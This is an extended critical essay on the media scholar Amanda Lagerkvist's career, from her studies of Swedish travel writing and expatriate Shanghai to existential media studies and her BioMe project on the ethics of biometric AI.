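# Amanda Lagerkvist: Her Career from Media History to the Study of Digital Existence and AI

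## Doctorate and early work: Swedish travellers in America and the new Shanghai, 2005 to 2013

Amanda Lagerkvist is a Swedish professor of media and communication studies at Uppsala University and the founder of existential media studies, a field that uses existential philosophy to study what it means to be human among digital media. She began as a cultural historian of media, writing about travel books and cities. After winning a Wallenberg Academy Fellowship, a Swedish research award, in 2013, she extended her interest in how people live with media to digital technology, and this led to her work on AI.

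Uppsala University's profile page, *Amanda Lagerkvist*, places her whole career in the humanistic, qualitative and phenomenological branch of media studies. Phenomenology is the part of philosophy that describes experience as a person has it. Media phenomenology studies how people live with and experience media, rather than only the content or ownership of media. Other researchers might ask who financed a Hollywood film set in New York or what stereotypes it contains, while a media phenomenologist would ask what someone who grew up on such films experiences on arriving in Manhattan.

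Her early work also draws on the idea of collective memory, the picture of the past that a group shares and keeps alive through schoolbooks, monuments, films and stories. In this sense, people can "remember" things they never saw. A tourist who knows the Shanghai of the 1930s only from films may feel nostalgic for it, and may choose her hotel because of that feeling.

### The dissertation on Swedish travel writing

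Lagerkvist took her doctorate in media and communication studies at Stockholm University in 2005. Her research touched on the United States, a sensitive subject in Sweden. In the foreword to *Från kulturimperialism till hybriditet* (2001) ("From Cultural Imperialism to Hybridity"), a survey of theories she wrote during her doctoral work, she recalls that people often pressed her to take a stand on the United States, its foreign policy and the global spread of its culture, though she only had material about Swedish media. So she examined the theories behind the dispute, comparing their definitions of culture, their models of communication and whether they accounted for power. Earlier writers, who warned of mass culture or American cultural imperialism, mostly treated communication as transmission, in which a message is sent and has an effect on its recipients. Later writers described hybrid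 or "creolised" cultures, in which recipients rework what they receive.

The dissertation, *Amerikafantasier* ("America Fantasies"), examines the text and pictures in Swedish travel writing about the United States from 1945 to 1963. At the time, American comic books, films and television were reaching Sweden, along with weekly magazines modelled on *Life*, and the United States Information Agency supplied films and booklets to win Europeans over in the Cold War. Lagerkvist's central claim is that the travellers therefore met a country they already knew. She reads their accounts of arriving in New York closely and finds what she calls a mediatized gaze, meaning that the writers saw the city through images they had brought with them. They often described the journey as if they had walked into a film.

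A related idea is the "medial attitude", which she sets out in an article from the doctoral project, *Swedes Visualize America* (2003). She adapted it from the literary scholar Edward Said's "textual attitude". A traveller with a medial attitude takes earlier media depictions of a place as the truth, and the visit serves to confirm them. Her example is the cover of a 1949 travel book by a clergyman, C.G. Hjelm, whose title means "Through My American Spectacles". Hjelm smiles from a montage of a city street, a Native American figure, a boy on a horse and the Statue of Liberty seen from the air. The spectacles make the view his own and lend him authority, since glasses help a person see better.

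Lagerkvist argues against the conclusion a critic of cultural imperialism would draw from that cover, that Hollywood had supplied Hjelm's ideas. She argues that Swedes also brought along a much older European habit of picturing other peoples from a position of superiority, and many of the same travellers attacked the power of the American mass media. She admits that her second example makes her argument harder to defend. The 1950 schoolbook *America: Glimpses of the USA* shows the country in fragments, as too big and too mobile to take in whole. One could read that as American self-praise, because the United States Information Service in Sweden had written parts of the book. Two covers cannot settle the matter, since they show how publishers packaged America for Swedish readers rather than what a traveller perceived.

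The dissertation draws on far more material, and its picture is less tidy. Lagerkvist distinguishes six stereotyped positions from which the travellers looked at America, and finds that they moved back and forth among them. Writers displayed the medial attitude as Tourist, Natural Scientist or Colonialist, but were more critical and more aware of looking as Anti-Hero, Detective or Flâneur (the idle stroller of French city literature). They were also ambivalent in writing about popular culture, which they enjoyed as young and playful, "just for fun", while worrying about the cinema, television, comic strips and illustrated magazines.

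The travellers implicitly treated American mass culture as feminine and thought it lacked history and maturity. When they described Americans, they took whiteness as the norm, with the man as breadwinner and the woman as the embodiment of feminine ideals, and presented Black and Native Americans in contrast to it. Yet they also saw Americans as upsetting the usual oppositions between masculine and feminine, high and low, and civilised and wild. Lagerkvist concludes that ambivalence was the dominant attitude throughout this literature, and she attributes it mainly to media. Because Swedes knew America at second hand, they could project their own hopes and fears onto it.

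That last step is probably the weakest. Travel books have conventions, and an author who compares the Manhattan skyline to a film may be reporting an experience or writing the arrival scene that readers expected. Readers can't tell which from the published text alone. For her next project, Lagerkvist went to the place she was studying and talked to people.

### From Stockholm to Shanghai

Her first post after the doctorate was a two-year postdoctoral position at Stockholm University, from 2005 to 2007. According to Uppsala University, the Foundation of Anna Ahlström and Ellen Terserus funded her project, "City of the Future", which dealt with time, media and multisensory immersion in Shanghai. From 2007 to 2010 she was a research fellow at the Swedish Institute for North American Studies, part of Uppsala University's Department of English. In 2010 she became a lecturer in media and communication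 studies at Södertörn University, near Stockholm, and an associate professor the same year. She stayed until 2013.

Lagerkvist did her research on Shanghai at an institute for American studies. Ideas about the future linked the two subjects. The Swedes in her dissertation had seen America as the place where modern life was happening first, and by the 2000s many people in the West were saying the same about Shanghai, whose economy had grown by about 12 percent a year from 1992 to 2007.

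According to *Shanghai Modern*, an article on the city's later redevelopment, Shanghai held a unique position in China and the world between the 1920s and the 1940s, a period historians call Shanghai Modern. When the boom came, Shanghai was already remembered as a city that had once represented the future. An early paper by Lagerkvist on the subject, "Future Lost and Resumed", appeared in the proceedings of *The ESF-LiU Conference*. She later called such remembered expectations "futures past".

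*Media and Memory in New Shanghai* (2013), the book that came out of these years, argues that Western elites in the city, by which Lagerkvist means tourists, expatriates and travel bloggers, take part in producing the new Shanghai. In her account, films and travel journalism circulate a picture of the glamorous old city, while the municipal government tells a single story that joins the future interwar Shanghai is remembered as promising to its own plans for the city's future. Westerners arrive with that story in their heads and act it out in what they do and feel there. Their nostalgia is useful to the city because it helps make the promised revival look real.

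Lagerkvist calls this acting out "performing", by which she does not mean pretending. Following the French theorists Henri Lefebvre and Michel de Certeau, she holds that people help make a city's spaces by how they move and feel in them. When planners restore a street as "old Shanghai", for example, the result depends partly on people walking down it as if it were old Shanghai.

### Americans behind the gates

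*A Virtual America* (Lagerkvist, 2010), an article from the same research, demonstrates the method most fully. It examines life in the walled housing compounds on the western edge of Shanghai. People of many nationalities live there, but several of Lagerkvist's American interviewees describe the compounds as American. She did three rounds of fieldwork in 2007 and 2009, holding 33 interviews with 35 Americans and five follow-ups, and could draw on 14 trips to the city over more than twelve years. Her interviewees included teachers, artists, actors and two chief executives, but the article concentrates on white women who had come because a company had posted their husbands there.

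The compounds had names like Forest Manor and Rancho Santa Fe, with houses in Antebellum, Norman and American Southwest styles and a Papa John's nearby. A villa on Forest Manor rented for between 6,000 and 12,000 dollars a month. The employer paid the rent, as well as for a private school, a driver and an *ayi*, or domestic helper. By several accounts, the husbands travelled so much that many saw their families for about 24 hours a month.

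Theorists already had an explanation for places like this. The geographer Edward Soja had described Orange County, California, as a theme-park landscape where simulation had taken over everyday life and even people's consciousness came pre-packaged. Some of the Americans in Shanghai largely agreed with him. John, a teacher from New York who lived in a Chinese neighbourhood, called the compounds a "sick replication of America". Lagerkvist's first impression was similar. She noticed the silence, a lone car, a guard and a gardener, and the place seemed to be asleep or waiting.

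But Lagerkvist then questions her own reaction, asking whether an intellectual's prejudice keeps her from seeing what the places do for their residents. The interviews support this suspicion. Lisa, a homemaker from Michigan, was comfortable moving in because the houses were similar in size and shape to those at home. Patricia, from Oregon, felt safer than she would have in the United States. Joanne, from South Carolina, liked the green space on her compound and laughed off everyone else's comparison of it to an American suburb, saying that people who made it had never been to one or the other. Rita, a lawyer who had represented poor clients in California, at first found the environment bizarre and took up Chinese partly to get out of it.

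Lagerkvist calls this "lived virtuality". The compounds are copies, but people lead actual lives in them, which include school runs, tennis, depression and wanting to leave. She also corrects the usual picture of a mobile global elite, since the women depended on a driver to go anywhere and the company could move the family to another country at short notice. Her argument against Soja works well because she asked the people themselves, while he had inferred their state of mind from the buildings around them.

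Her other main idea has less support. She describes the compounds as "time capsules" that preserve America as a set of period styles, so that the country that used to stand for the future now looks like a thing of the past in the middle of a rapidly advancing city. This attractive idea ties the article to the book, but none of the residents she interviewed expresses it in the passages she quotes. The closest comment comes from a woman in a 2005 *Business Week* article, who spoke of moving into a "Norman Rockwell lifestyle", after the painter of small-town America. The time capsule is mostly Lagerkvist's interpretation of the architecture, and she acknowledges elsewhere in her own article that she risks over-interpreting what she saw.

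Studying a Chinese city through its Western elites raises a larger difficulty. By the article's figures, Shanghai had some 200,000 expatriates among nearly 21 million people, or about one in a hundred. Lagerkvist largely rejects a comparison with the colonial concessions, the districts that foreigners governed until the 1940s, because the Chinese state owned the land and Chinese and Hong Kong developers typically owned the houses. The remote location also suggests to her that the authorities wanted foreigners at the margin. This Chinese control is slightly at odds with the claim that Westerners help to produce the city. They plainly contribute to its image and to the market for its nostalgia, but interviews with them can't establish how much further their influence goes.

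Nor can we learn from such interviews what the same places mean to Chinese people, who appear in the article mainly as builders, helpers and drivers. One exception is Shirley Yeung, a banker born in Guangzhou, who told *Business Week* that Forest Manor made her think of Disneyland. She had bought a mock-Tudor mansion there for about 770,000 dollars and seen its value double in two years. For her the compound may have had little to do with a frozen America. *The Invisible Turn to the Future*, an article on Shanghai's commemorative culture, discusses the Chinese side of the city's public memory, including the national monuments that survived the political struggles of the Mao era. Lagerkvist limits her claims in *A Virtual America*, which does not set out to cover even the whole American experience of Shanghai.

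In her later writing, Lagerkvist still asks how a thing feels to those who live with it before accepting a theory of what it does to them. She also returns to time, especially to futures that people have been promised. In an article for *Nordicom Review*, Lagerkvist (2009) had already applied that interest to technology. She warned against reductive accounts of "new media" and called for attention to the history of the technological imaginary, the hopes and fears that people attach to machines. The theme recurs in her later criticism of predictions about AI, but she was not following a plan, since her next subject was grief. When the Shanghai book appeared in July 2013, her author's note listed two projects under way, one on how Swedes remembered the television coverage of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and one on the existential side of commemorating traumas that people had lived through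 on a screen.

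## The Wallenberg fellowship and the founding of existential media studies, 2013 to 2022

A Wallenberg Academy Fellowship is a five-year grant that the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation gives to promising younger researchers in any discipline. According to the University of Gothenburg, universities nominate candidates, five royal academies assess them and draw up a shortlist, and the foundation makes the final choice. Fellows get 5 to 9 million kronor and a place in a mentoring programme, and can later apply for five more years.

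Wallenberg Academy Fellows (2013), the official list of that year's appointments, lists 33 researchers, of whom 26 worked in medicine, natural science or engineering and three, including Lagerkvist, in the humanities. She was still at Södertörn University, but Stockholm University had nominated her, and she ran the grant-funded programme at Stockholm, "Existential Terrains: Memory and Meaning in Cultures of Connectivity". It began in January 2014 and, by her own account, ended in 2018, though Uppsala University's *The Uppsala Hub for Digital Existence* dates her fellowship from 2014 to 2019.

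The official list introduces her project with the 2009 murder of a young woman by teenagers in Stureby, a suburb of Stockholm. A wave of public grief followed online, and people in Sweden then debated whether website owners, parents and society at large were responsible for how young people encountered death on the internet. Lagerkvist had started on the subject while still writing about Shanghai. In *Whispers of a Secret*, an essay on her intellectual debts, she recalls that reading the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard in the spring of 2010 made her want to "existentialize" media theory, and that she conceived the programme in 2011.

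### From cities to mourning

In *New Memory Cultures and Death* (2013), Lagerkvist argues that people now encounter death in everyday life when they blog about a terminal illness, write to a dead friend on Facebook or light a digital candle. She thinks they also defer it, because the dead keep their profiles and others go on writing to them. She argues that this no longer fits the account media scholars often gave, in which modern societies had moved death out of everyday life and the media had then brought it back as news and crime drama.

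One of her examples is I Memorial, an online service for people planning their own deaths. Users could record their life story for an "I-Tomb" in a virtual cemetery, write messages for delivery on a set date (such as a son's 21st birthday), and leave funeral instructions and passwords. Lagerkvist sees in this a wish to keep control over death, even though nobody can.

Lagerkvist calls what such users are looking for "existential security", a sense that life is coherent and has a direction. The sociologist Anthony Giddens had written about "ontological security", the everyday trust that people and things will stay roughly as they are, and Lagerkvist adds meaning and purpose to this. She knows that her term is close to a contradiction, since she holds that human existence is uncertain, and she uses it to describe the search for security rather than a state people reach.

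The internet can also make the search harder. Facebook may bring up an old thread after a mourner has settled the matter, and a funeral home may track people who leave condolences and show them advertisements. Lagerkvist took much of this from other researchers and added a few examples from a pilot study, so the article is mainly a plan for research and can't establish how often online mourning helps or hurts.

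Lagerkvist widened the plan in two further articles. In 2014 she wrote about television programmes that mark the anniversary of a public trauma. She argued that viewers who return to them each year are looking for "communitas", the anthropologist Victor Turner's word for the deep fellowship people can feel in a ritual. The following year she described a "netlore of the infinite". She argued that people use digital culture to reach for eternity, even though it moves fast and things in it are soon forgotten. They archive their lives, address the dead directly, and sometimes speak of the internet as a kind of heaven. For this article she drew mostly on existing research from Northern Europe and the United States, and she turned to new Swedish material later.

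The fullest of the Swedish studies is an article Lagerkvist published in 2017 with Yvonne Andersson, who had earlier written about bloggers and death. They examined online support groups for the bereaved and blogs about terminal illness, both of which women dominate in Sweden. The main group they studied was VIMIL, an online network that five women and two men set up in 1999. By 2016 it had more than 600 members. About 89 percent were women, and most members had lost a partner. Lagerkvist and Andersson read the network's open guestbook, its publicity material and newspaper articles about it.

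They call the moment when illness or death cuts off a person's life story "the grand interruption". Their central finding is that the internet then becomes a lifeline. Members often offer one another the assurance that somebody is there, more than stories or advice. They also use the material to argue that some theorists of affect (bodily feeling and its transmission) stress the forces of life so heavily that they lose sight of a person's death. In their view, a website is a lifeline only because somebody is ill or bereaved.

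The evidence for the lifeline is good but limited. People did write these things to one another, and the members had kept the network going for 17 years. But an open guestbook overrepresents the people it helped, since those it didn't help would probably have left without writing. VIMIL also arranged meetings in person, so it is hard to tell how much of the comfort came from the internet and how much from simply meeting other widows and widowers.

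### Thrownness and the limit situation

Lagerkvist was meanwhile developing a theory to connect these studies. It starts from thrownness, the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for finding oneself in a world one did not choose. In *Existential media* (Lagerkvist, 2016), she extends the idea to digital surroundings. A teenager today, for example, did not choose for friendship, school and banking to depend on digital networks, but has to live in a world where they do. Lagerkvist traces this digital thrownness through four themes: death, time, being there, and being in and with the world.

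Thrownness is constant, but most people rarely notice it. To describe the moments when they do, Lagerkvist uses the concept of the limit situation, from another German philosopher, Karl Jaspers. Death, suffering, struggle and guilt are limit situations because nobody can escape or master them. People can leave or change most other situations, for example by quitting a bad job. Jaspers held that a person who faces a limit situation instead of looking away may become fully themselves in it.

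Jaspers similarly thought that people can't quite put into words the most important things they have to tell one another, so speech fails when most depends on it. He thought this failure can begin a deeper kind of communication.

In 2013, Lagerkvist quoted an exchange from VIMIL's guestbook that illustrates the concepts. Lea had lost her partner to cancer almost three months earlier. She wrote that an empty calendar, which used to mean time together, now frightened her. Selma, whose husband had died suddenly some months before, replied that Friday nights were horrible and that classical music and walks helped. She added, "And you are not alone! We are here." Lea answered that she felt warm inside and wanted to believe things would improve, because the people telling her so knew what mourning was.

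Lea did not choose her new life, which is thrownness in its older form, or a world in which the people who best understand her are strangers on a website, which is its digital form. Her loss is a limit situation, since no advice will bring her partner back. Selma can't say anything equal to that loss, and in the end she offers her presence.

According to Lagerkvist, existential media have four properties, and the guestbook has them all. It is part of the infrastructure of Lea's life. It puts her in an uncertain position, because she can't know who will read her message or whether anyone will reply. It brings out a vulnerability that both women share, and it calls for a response, which Selma could have withheld. Lagerkvist calls people like Lea and Selma "coexisters". She prefers the word to "users", which suggests somebody competent who wants to get something done.

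Grief researchers had already observed, without drawing on Jaspers, that bereaved people value the company of others with the same kind of loss. Lagerkvist adds an explanation of why such a slight message can matter so much. When nothing can be repaired, another person's presence may be the only help. The guestbook offers less evidence for Jaspers' further claim that a person can become themselves in such a situation. Three messages show that Lea felt better that day, but a researcher would have to follow her for years to see more than that.

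*Existential Media* (Lagerkvist, 2022), her third monograph, brings the theory and the studies together. She argues that media studies has an "existential deficit" because its scholars had written about identity, politics, surveillance and corporate power, but seldom about what it means to exist among media as someone who will die. She proposes putting the mourner at the centre of the discipline. Four chapters on online bereavement treat media as metric, caring, transcendent and anticipatory. Her interviewees describe the company they found online as genuine, and for some it was decisive. They were less sure about sympathy in the form of "likes" and follower counts, and relatives of the dead could struggle to leave the online world. Lagerkvist concludes that the internet, commonly pictured as boundless, has limits too. She also calls the present age as a whole a digital limit situation, an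 idea that became central to her writing on AI.

The charge of a deficit is a fair criticism of media theory but a less fair one of media research. In 2013 Lagerkvist herself cited about a dozen earlier studies of online memorials, suicide and illness blogs. She thought they lacked a philosophy that connected them.

### The debt to John Durham Peters

Much of that philosophy came to her through the American media historian John Durham Peters and his book *Speaking into the Air* (1999). Peters criticized the ideal of communication as a dialogue in which two minds meet. He argued that people never have direct access to each other's consciousness and can only interpret the traces that others leave. On this view, communication at a distance is hard to distinguish from communication with the dead, since in both cases a person sends words to someone absent and may get no reply. Writing to a dead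 partner on a memorial page therefore illustrates what all communication is like and is not a marginal subject for media studies.

In a later book, *The Marvelous Clouds* (2015), Peters described media as what makes a way of life possible, as a ship makes the sea passable. Lagerkvist adopted this idea too, but stresses that such infrastructure also sets limits. She had disagreed with him in 2013 over his claim that modern people lack the customs they need to mourn, arguing that the many new forms of online mourning showed he was wrong.

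Lagerkvist also describes the reception of *Speaking into the Air* in Sweden. She was a doctoral student when it arrived and remembers professors whispering about it, some in admiration and some in bewilderment, while others found it too religious. A search of Swedish databases found no reviews. She suggests that dialogue was close to sacred in a country whose labour peace rested on decades of talks between unions and employers, and that broadcasters had spread the values those talks produced. She also suggests that Swedish media studies leaned towards journalism and social science.

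Her account is vivid, though she admits that her memories are impressionistic. The explanation it offers is hard to test, because plenty of good foreign books go unreviewed in a small country. The silence was also not complete, since she mentions in her footnotes that Peters gave three lectures in Stockholm as a visiting professor in 2001 and that a colleague at Malmö recalled teaching the book to undergraduates.

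### Building a field

Existential Terrains also started DIGMEX, an interdisciplinary network that, according to Uppsala University, grew to more than 180 scholars, including philosophers of technology, internet researchers and specialists in religion and the media. The network held international conferences in 2015 and 2017. Peters, a critic of dialogue, gave a keynote lecture at the 2015 conference. It took place at the Sigtuna Foundation near Stockholm, a venue associated with dialogue in Sweden, where unions and employers held talks in the 1920s.

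Lagerkvist then edited a book, *Digital Existence*, which came out in 2019 with a foreword by Peters. In her invitation to authors, which Mark Carrigan posted as *Call for chapters* (2016), she asked what it means to be human in the digital age and took up Peters' suggestion that media studies might succeed metaphysics as the field that accounts for everything that is. In her introduction to the book, *Digital existence*, she divides the subject into ontology (the conditions of existence), ethics (how people experience it), and transcendence (what they strive for).

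The chapters of *Digital Existence*, which Lagerkvist edited, range from Margaret Schwartz on thrownness, vulnerability and care as a feminist ontology to Yvette Granata on the Bielefeld Conspiracy, a German internet joke that the city of Bielefeld does not exist. This range drew in people from many disciplines, but it also makes it harder to say what a scholar must believe to belong to the field. Lagerkvist was a visiting scholar at King's College London in 2018/19, and by then she was presenting existential media studies as an emerging field.

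Uppsala University describes Existential Terrains as the first media studies project in the world to research the existential side of digitalisation both empirically and theoretically. The claim, with all its qualifications, may be true. Others had taken one approach or the other, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who applied Kierkegaard to technology in the early 2000s.

### How scholars received the book

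Charles Ess and James Rovira (2022) were among the first to respond to *Existential Media*, in *pubs*, an exchange on the Humanist Discussion Group's mailing list. Ess, a philosopher who writes on digital ethics, recommended the book without reservation. He said he knew of nobody who had developed existential approaches to technology so coherently and comprehensively, and he valued it above all as a practical book that helps people face their mortality. He also disclosed that he had advised two of Lagerkvist's projects since about 2014 and that the work sometimes reflected his own views. He told readers to listen instead to two well-known media scholars, Nick Couldry and Zizi Papacharissi, but the comments he quoted from them read like book-jacket endorsements.

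Rovira quibbled with the title, objecting that media are not existential because only a thinking and acting person can consider things existentially. Lagerkvist's four properties provide a basis for an answer. She claims that a guestbook helps make up the situation in which Lea has to exist, not that it has an existence of its own to worry about. Rovira is right that the title blurs this, and readers could easily take it to mean that some media are profound and others are not.

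The most searching criticism came from a doctoral student at Lund University, who reviewed the book for a Swedish theological quarterly in 2022. She called it innovative and already something of a key work, but found its breadth overwhelming at times and its thread hard to follow. Lagerkvist uses "limit" to mean tension, interruption, vulnerability, transcendence and responsibility, and the reviewer wanted her to distinguish between these meanings. The reviewer also asked why Lagerkvist wrote in such a hurry when she recommends slowness and care.

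The reviewer's most serious objection is about ethics. Lagerkvist moves from claiming that people in a limit situation are responsible for what they do to claiming that they should act in particular ways, and the reviewer found no argument for this step. This seems correct. Selma can't avoid choosing whether to answer Lea, but it doesn't follow that she should answer. Most people would think she should, but their reason would be kindness, which isn't part of the concept of a limit situation. The gap matters more when Lagerkvist turns from mourners to technology policy, where people disagree about what responsibility requires.

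### Who "we" are

Lagerkvist often writes of "we" and "the human", terms that feminist and posthumanist scholars have criticized for decades. They argue that "the human" of Western philosophy was in practice a self-sufficient man, and that talk of a common fate hides how unequally people suffer and die. The concern applies to her own material. VIMIL estimated that about five of its members had a different cultural or religious background and that about five had lost a same-sex partner. In 2015 she had promised to consider gender, ethnicity, religion, age and class as far as the sources allowed, but a group like this allows little comparison.

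Her reply, in *Whispers of a Secret*, is that the coexister differs from the "masculine, autonomous self" of liberal humanism. Coexisters are mortal, embodied and dependent on one another, and they have no finished self before they relate to others. She speaks of people "in all our diversity and common humanity" and insists that everyone is a coexister. *New Book*, the announcement of *Existential Media* on a mailing list for internet researchers, lists disability studies among the fields the book engages with, and her later work on biometric AI engages with the field much more.

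This answers the complaint about the self-sufficient man, because her theory starts from dependence. It does less to address inequality. Although everyone will die, some people have no support group in their own language, or lack the time and confidence to write in one. That objection doesn't undermine Lagerkvist's general claims about vulnerability, but her claims about what the internet does for mourners are, for now, mainly about Swedish women.

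### The honorary doctorate and the title of founder

In November 2026 the University of Southern Denmark awarded Lagerkvist an honorary doctorate. NordMedia Network's *University of Southern Denmark Awards Honorary Doctorate* (2026) calls her the founder of existential media studies and says her 2022 book is widely regarded as foundational.

For years the title of founder had come mainly from her own university's pages. Her profile there calls her "a founder" in one place and "founder" in another, and her research hub's page says she inaugurated the field as a Wallenberg fellow. Uppsala University's *Föredrag om existentiella mediestudier* (2019), the notice of a talk she gave in Malmö, refers to four works in the emergent field. Three are her own and the fourth is by Ess, her adviser. Peters is hardly an independent source either, since he wrote the foreword to *Digital Existence*.

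The Danish degree is therefore the strongest outside recognition so far. The Lund reviewer also credited her with leading the way into a new field. There is little doubt that Lagerkvist named the field, wrote its main theoretical book and organised its network. It is less clear how many scholars outside her own projects and publications now work under that name.

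## The Uppsala professorship and the study of biometric AI, 2019 to 2026

Lagerkvist joined Uppsala University's Department of Informatics and Media as a senior research fellow in 2019 and became a full professor on 15 September 2020. Between those dates she won the grant that made AI her main subject.

She also heads the Uppsala Hub for Digital Existence, the department's research group for existential media studies, where media scholars work with philosophers of technology, designers and artists. The Hub is connected to the Human Observatory for Digital Existence, which has worked with museums, charities, companies, public authorities and the Sigtuna Foundation since 2015. Uppsala University says the Observatory's purpose is to "monitor what happens to human value in an age of dramatic technological ...". In practice it mostly holds conversations, such as a podcast that a chaplain recorded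 before an audience in January 2024 with guests who use digital media in therapy and pastoral care. They discussed whether people online can really hear and answer one another.

### The WASP-HS grant

The grant came from WASP-HS, the Swedish research programme on AI and autonomous systems in the humanities and social sciences. Two Wallenberg foundations started it with 660 million kronor over ten years. It works alongside WASP, an older and larger programme of basic research on AI, autonomous systems and software, to which another Wallenberg foundation had already given 3 billion kronor. In September 2019, Uppsala University's *Major investment in research on impact of artificial intelligence* (2019) announced 16 WASP-HS projects that would share 96 million kronor. Lagerkvist's project, BioMe, received 6 million over five years.

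Peter Wallenberg Jr, who chaired one of the foundations, said in the announcement that users of the new technology needed to "accept and feel comfortable using it". That aim was awkward for Lagerkvist, who wanted to ask whether people should have to use it at all. Kerstin Sahlin, who chaired the programme, described its purpose more openly, as keeping technology in line with human values. The funding does not seem to have softened Lagerkvist's conclusions, since she soon argued that there are places AI should not reach.

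BioMe ran from 2020 to 2024 and studied how people live with biometric AI, systems that identify or measure people from their bodies, such as phones that recognise their owner's face and watches that record a pulse. Uppsala University's *BioMe* lists the project's disciplines as media studies, philosophy, law and information systems, and describes five studies. Lagerkvist studied disability. Matilda Tudor, a media phenomenologist, studied the experience of being seen, and Jacek Smolicki, an artist and researcher, studied the capture of voices. Jenny Eriksson Lundström examined biometrics in law enforcement. Maria Rogg, a doctoral student with a background in design, studied biohackers, people who experiment on their own bodies with technology. Charles Ess advised on ethics.

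The team's members also varied in their methods. They planned to find out how people experience these technologies, but Smolicki also works through sound walks and installations, and Rogg works with the biohackers on her research. The team also planned to hold workshops with the Chalmers AI Research Centre in Gothenburg, because Lagerkvist wanted to reach the engineers.

### Safe zones

In Uppsala University's April 2020 interview *She studies AI as existential media*, Lagerkvist said it would be wonderful if technology could help with the pandemic or the climate crisis. But she objected to talk of AI as a force of nature, since people build it for particular purposes, and asked whether we need to automate everything just because we can. She suggested that society might need "safe zones" free from automation. Her main worry about biometric tracking was for people who depend on not being seen,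 such as undocumented migrants. The project description presents the same worry as a question of human dignity, because biometric systems assign people to personality types and mark some of them as risks.

Lagerkvist did not say where the zones should be, but the idea suits face recognition better than the more familiar remedy of letting people opt out. Opting out is simple at an automated passport gate, which typically compares a traveller's face with the photograph in her own passport. If she objects, she can go to an officer, provided there still is one. A police camera in a public square compares every passer-by with a list of wanted people. It can't exclude those who object, because it would have to recognise them first, so the only real choice is whether to have the camera there at all.

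The University of Gothenburg's *AI forces democratic society to rethink* reports on legislation that allows the Swedish police to use real-time face recognition. In it, the informatics researcher Marie Eneman says that algorithms now exercise public authority alongside civil servants.

### The border, the bedroom and the biohacker

The team's fullest joint statement is an article that Lagerkvist and her BioMe colleagues published in 2022. They begin with the European Commission's demand for "human-centric" AI and ask who this human is. They answer that in most guidelines he is an independent individual who knows his own mind and mainly needs protection from interference. They want to replace him with the coexister, the mortal and dependent person of Lagerkvist's earlier theory. They also distinguish the "existential body", which a person lives in, from the "biometric body", which a system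 assembles from measurements. They argue that biometric AI treats the existential body as if it were only the biometric one, and illustrate this with three imagined scenes.

In the border scenario, the reader takes the role of an immigration officer near the end of a night shift. A woman in a hijab is holding a baby and has other children with her. Her documents look ordinary, but the system can't find her records. She asks whether something is wrong. The officer keeps his eyes on the screen and then calls security, although he knows from experience that his colleagues will let her through in an hour or so.

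According to the paper, both people have lost something. The woman's identity now depends on a database, and nothing she says counts against it. The officer has stopped using his practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular case requires. The argument draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's face places us under an obligation to them. The paper argues that a system that reduces the face to measuring points removes the occasion for that obligation.

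Their evidence is philosophy, theoretical work on borders, and research on racial and gender bias in automated systems. They report no interviews with travellers and no error rates. They concede that human guards are often biased too, but say that a guard at least offers the possibility of dialogue. In their own scene, though, the guard is present and the woman speaks to him.

He chooses to believe the screen. Whether travellers fare better with guards or with gates depends on how often each makes mistakes and how quickly somebody corrects them, which we can't learn from an imagined queue.

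In a scene from the paper, a couple lie talking in bed at the end of the day. One asks the other a question, and the smart speaker answers instead. The reader, who is placed in the scene, sleeps badly that night and a few days later starts seeing advertisements for insomnia treatment. According to the paper, the couple have lost a "right to opacity", which goes further than privacy as people usually understand it and covers being inconsistent, dishonourable or simply dull without being recorded.

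The paper does not limit this right to the family home. It cites the 2018 scandal over Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, which had shared users' HIV status with other companies. For many users, the app was an intimate space in the same sense as a bedroom.

Grindr is a real case, so the evidence is stronger here than at the border, but the case involved health status in an app, with no voice or face recognition. The other evidence consists of Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, in which companies turn records of behaviour into predictions they can sell, and figures for the spread of voice assistants, including a forecast that there would be almost as many assistants as people on the planet by 2021. This evidence suggests that companies have a motive and an opportunity to listen. It doesn't show whether couples talk or sleep differently beside a smart speaker, which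 an interviewer could ask them.

The last scene is a champagne party where a company leader announces the end of human evolution and offers every guest a microchip in the arm for payments and identification. The reader, who arrived sceptical, joins the queue. Weeks later, the news reports that a company has used implants to extract data for sale to people connected with a right-wing populist party.

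The loss in this case is of bodily integrity and, eventually, of the freedom to refuse. The authors admit that biohackers are mostly a technically skilled elite, and that many want to protect marginalised people from racism, sexism or ableism. But the authors fear what will happen if implants become normal, and imagine asylum seekers having to accept a chip to enter Europe. They point out that European authorities already store asylum seekers' body data and use it to restrict their movements.

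That makes the fear reasonable, but the scene is the least convincing of the three. The implants people use for payments and doors are generally passive tags with no battery, which respond only to a reader held close to the skin. They store a number and measure nothing, so it is doubtful whether they count as biometrics. The paper also asks whether the body should be an absolute limit to devices that listen and calculate. Such a limit would need an exception for pacemakers, which the paper mentions as life-saving, and somebody would have to decide which other exceptions to allow.

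In Shanghai, Lagerkvist had distrusted her first impression of the walled compounds and asked the residents about them. The 2022 article has no such step. The authors openly say they invented the scenes, and a theoretical essay doesn't have to report fieldwork. But they also claim that people feel biometrics in their bodies, and to support that claim they would need to hear from those people.

### A border agency buys face recognition

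The paper proposes an "existential ethics of care" in response to these losses. It builds on feminist philosophers such as Nel Noddings and Joan Tronto, who start from people's dependence on one another. Care includes everything people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. It requires putting oneself in another person's place, beginning with those most exposed to harm, and extends to people in the future.

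If a border agency were deciding whether to buy face recognition gates, a conventional review would check the legal basis, the accuracy for different groups of travellers, the storage of data and the procedure for complaints. An official who took the article seriously would begin with the woman and her baby. He would ask what happens to the people the gate rejects, whether an officer can overrule it and has time to listen, whether the officer's superiors will blame him if he is wrong, and what a later government might do with the data. These are good questions, and they could lead the agency to insist on a staffed desk beside the gates or decide not to buy them.

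But the agency may still face a hard choice after asking them. If the gates wrongly stopped 10 travellers in every 10,000 and tired officers wrongly stopped 50, with foreign-looking people over-represented among those 50, the agency would have to decide whether sparing 40 people in every 10,000 an interrogation was worth giving up the human encounter for everyone. Concern for the exhausted mother could favour the gates, which would be more likely to let her get her children to bed, or the officer, who might listen if the gates failed her. The paper offers no way to rank these considerations. It also gives regulators no error rate above which the agency must stop, no test for finding the agency at fault, and no specification for designers to build to.

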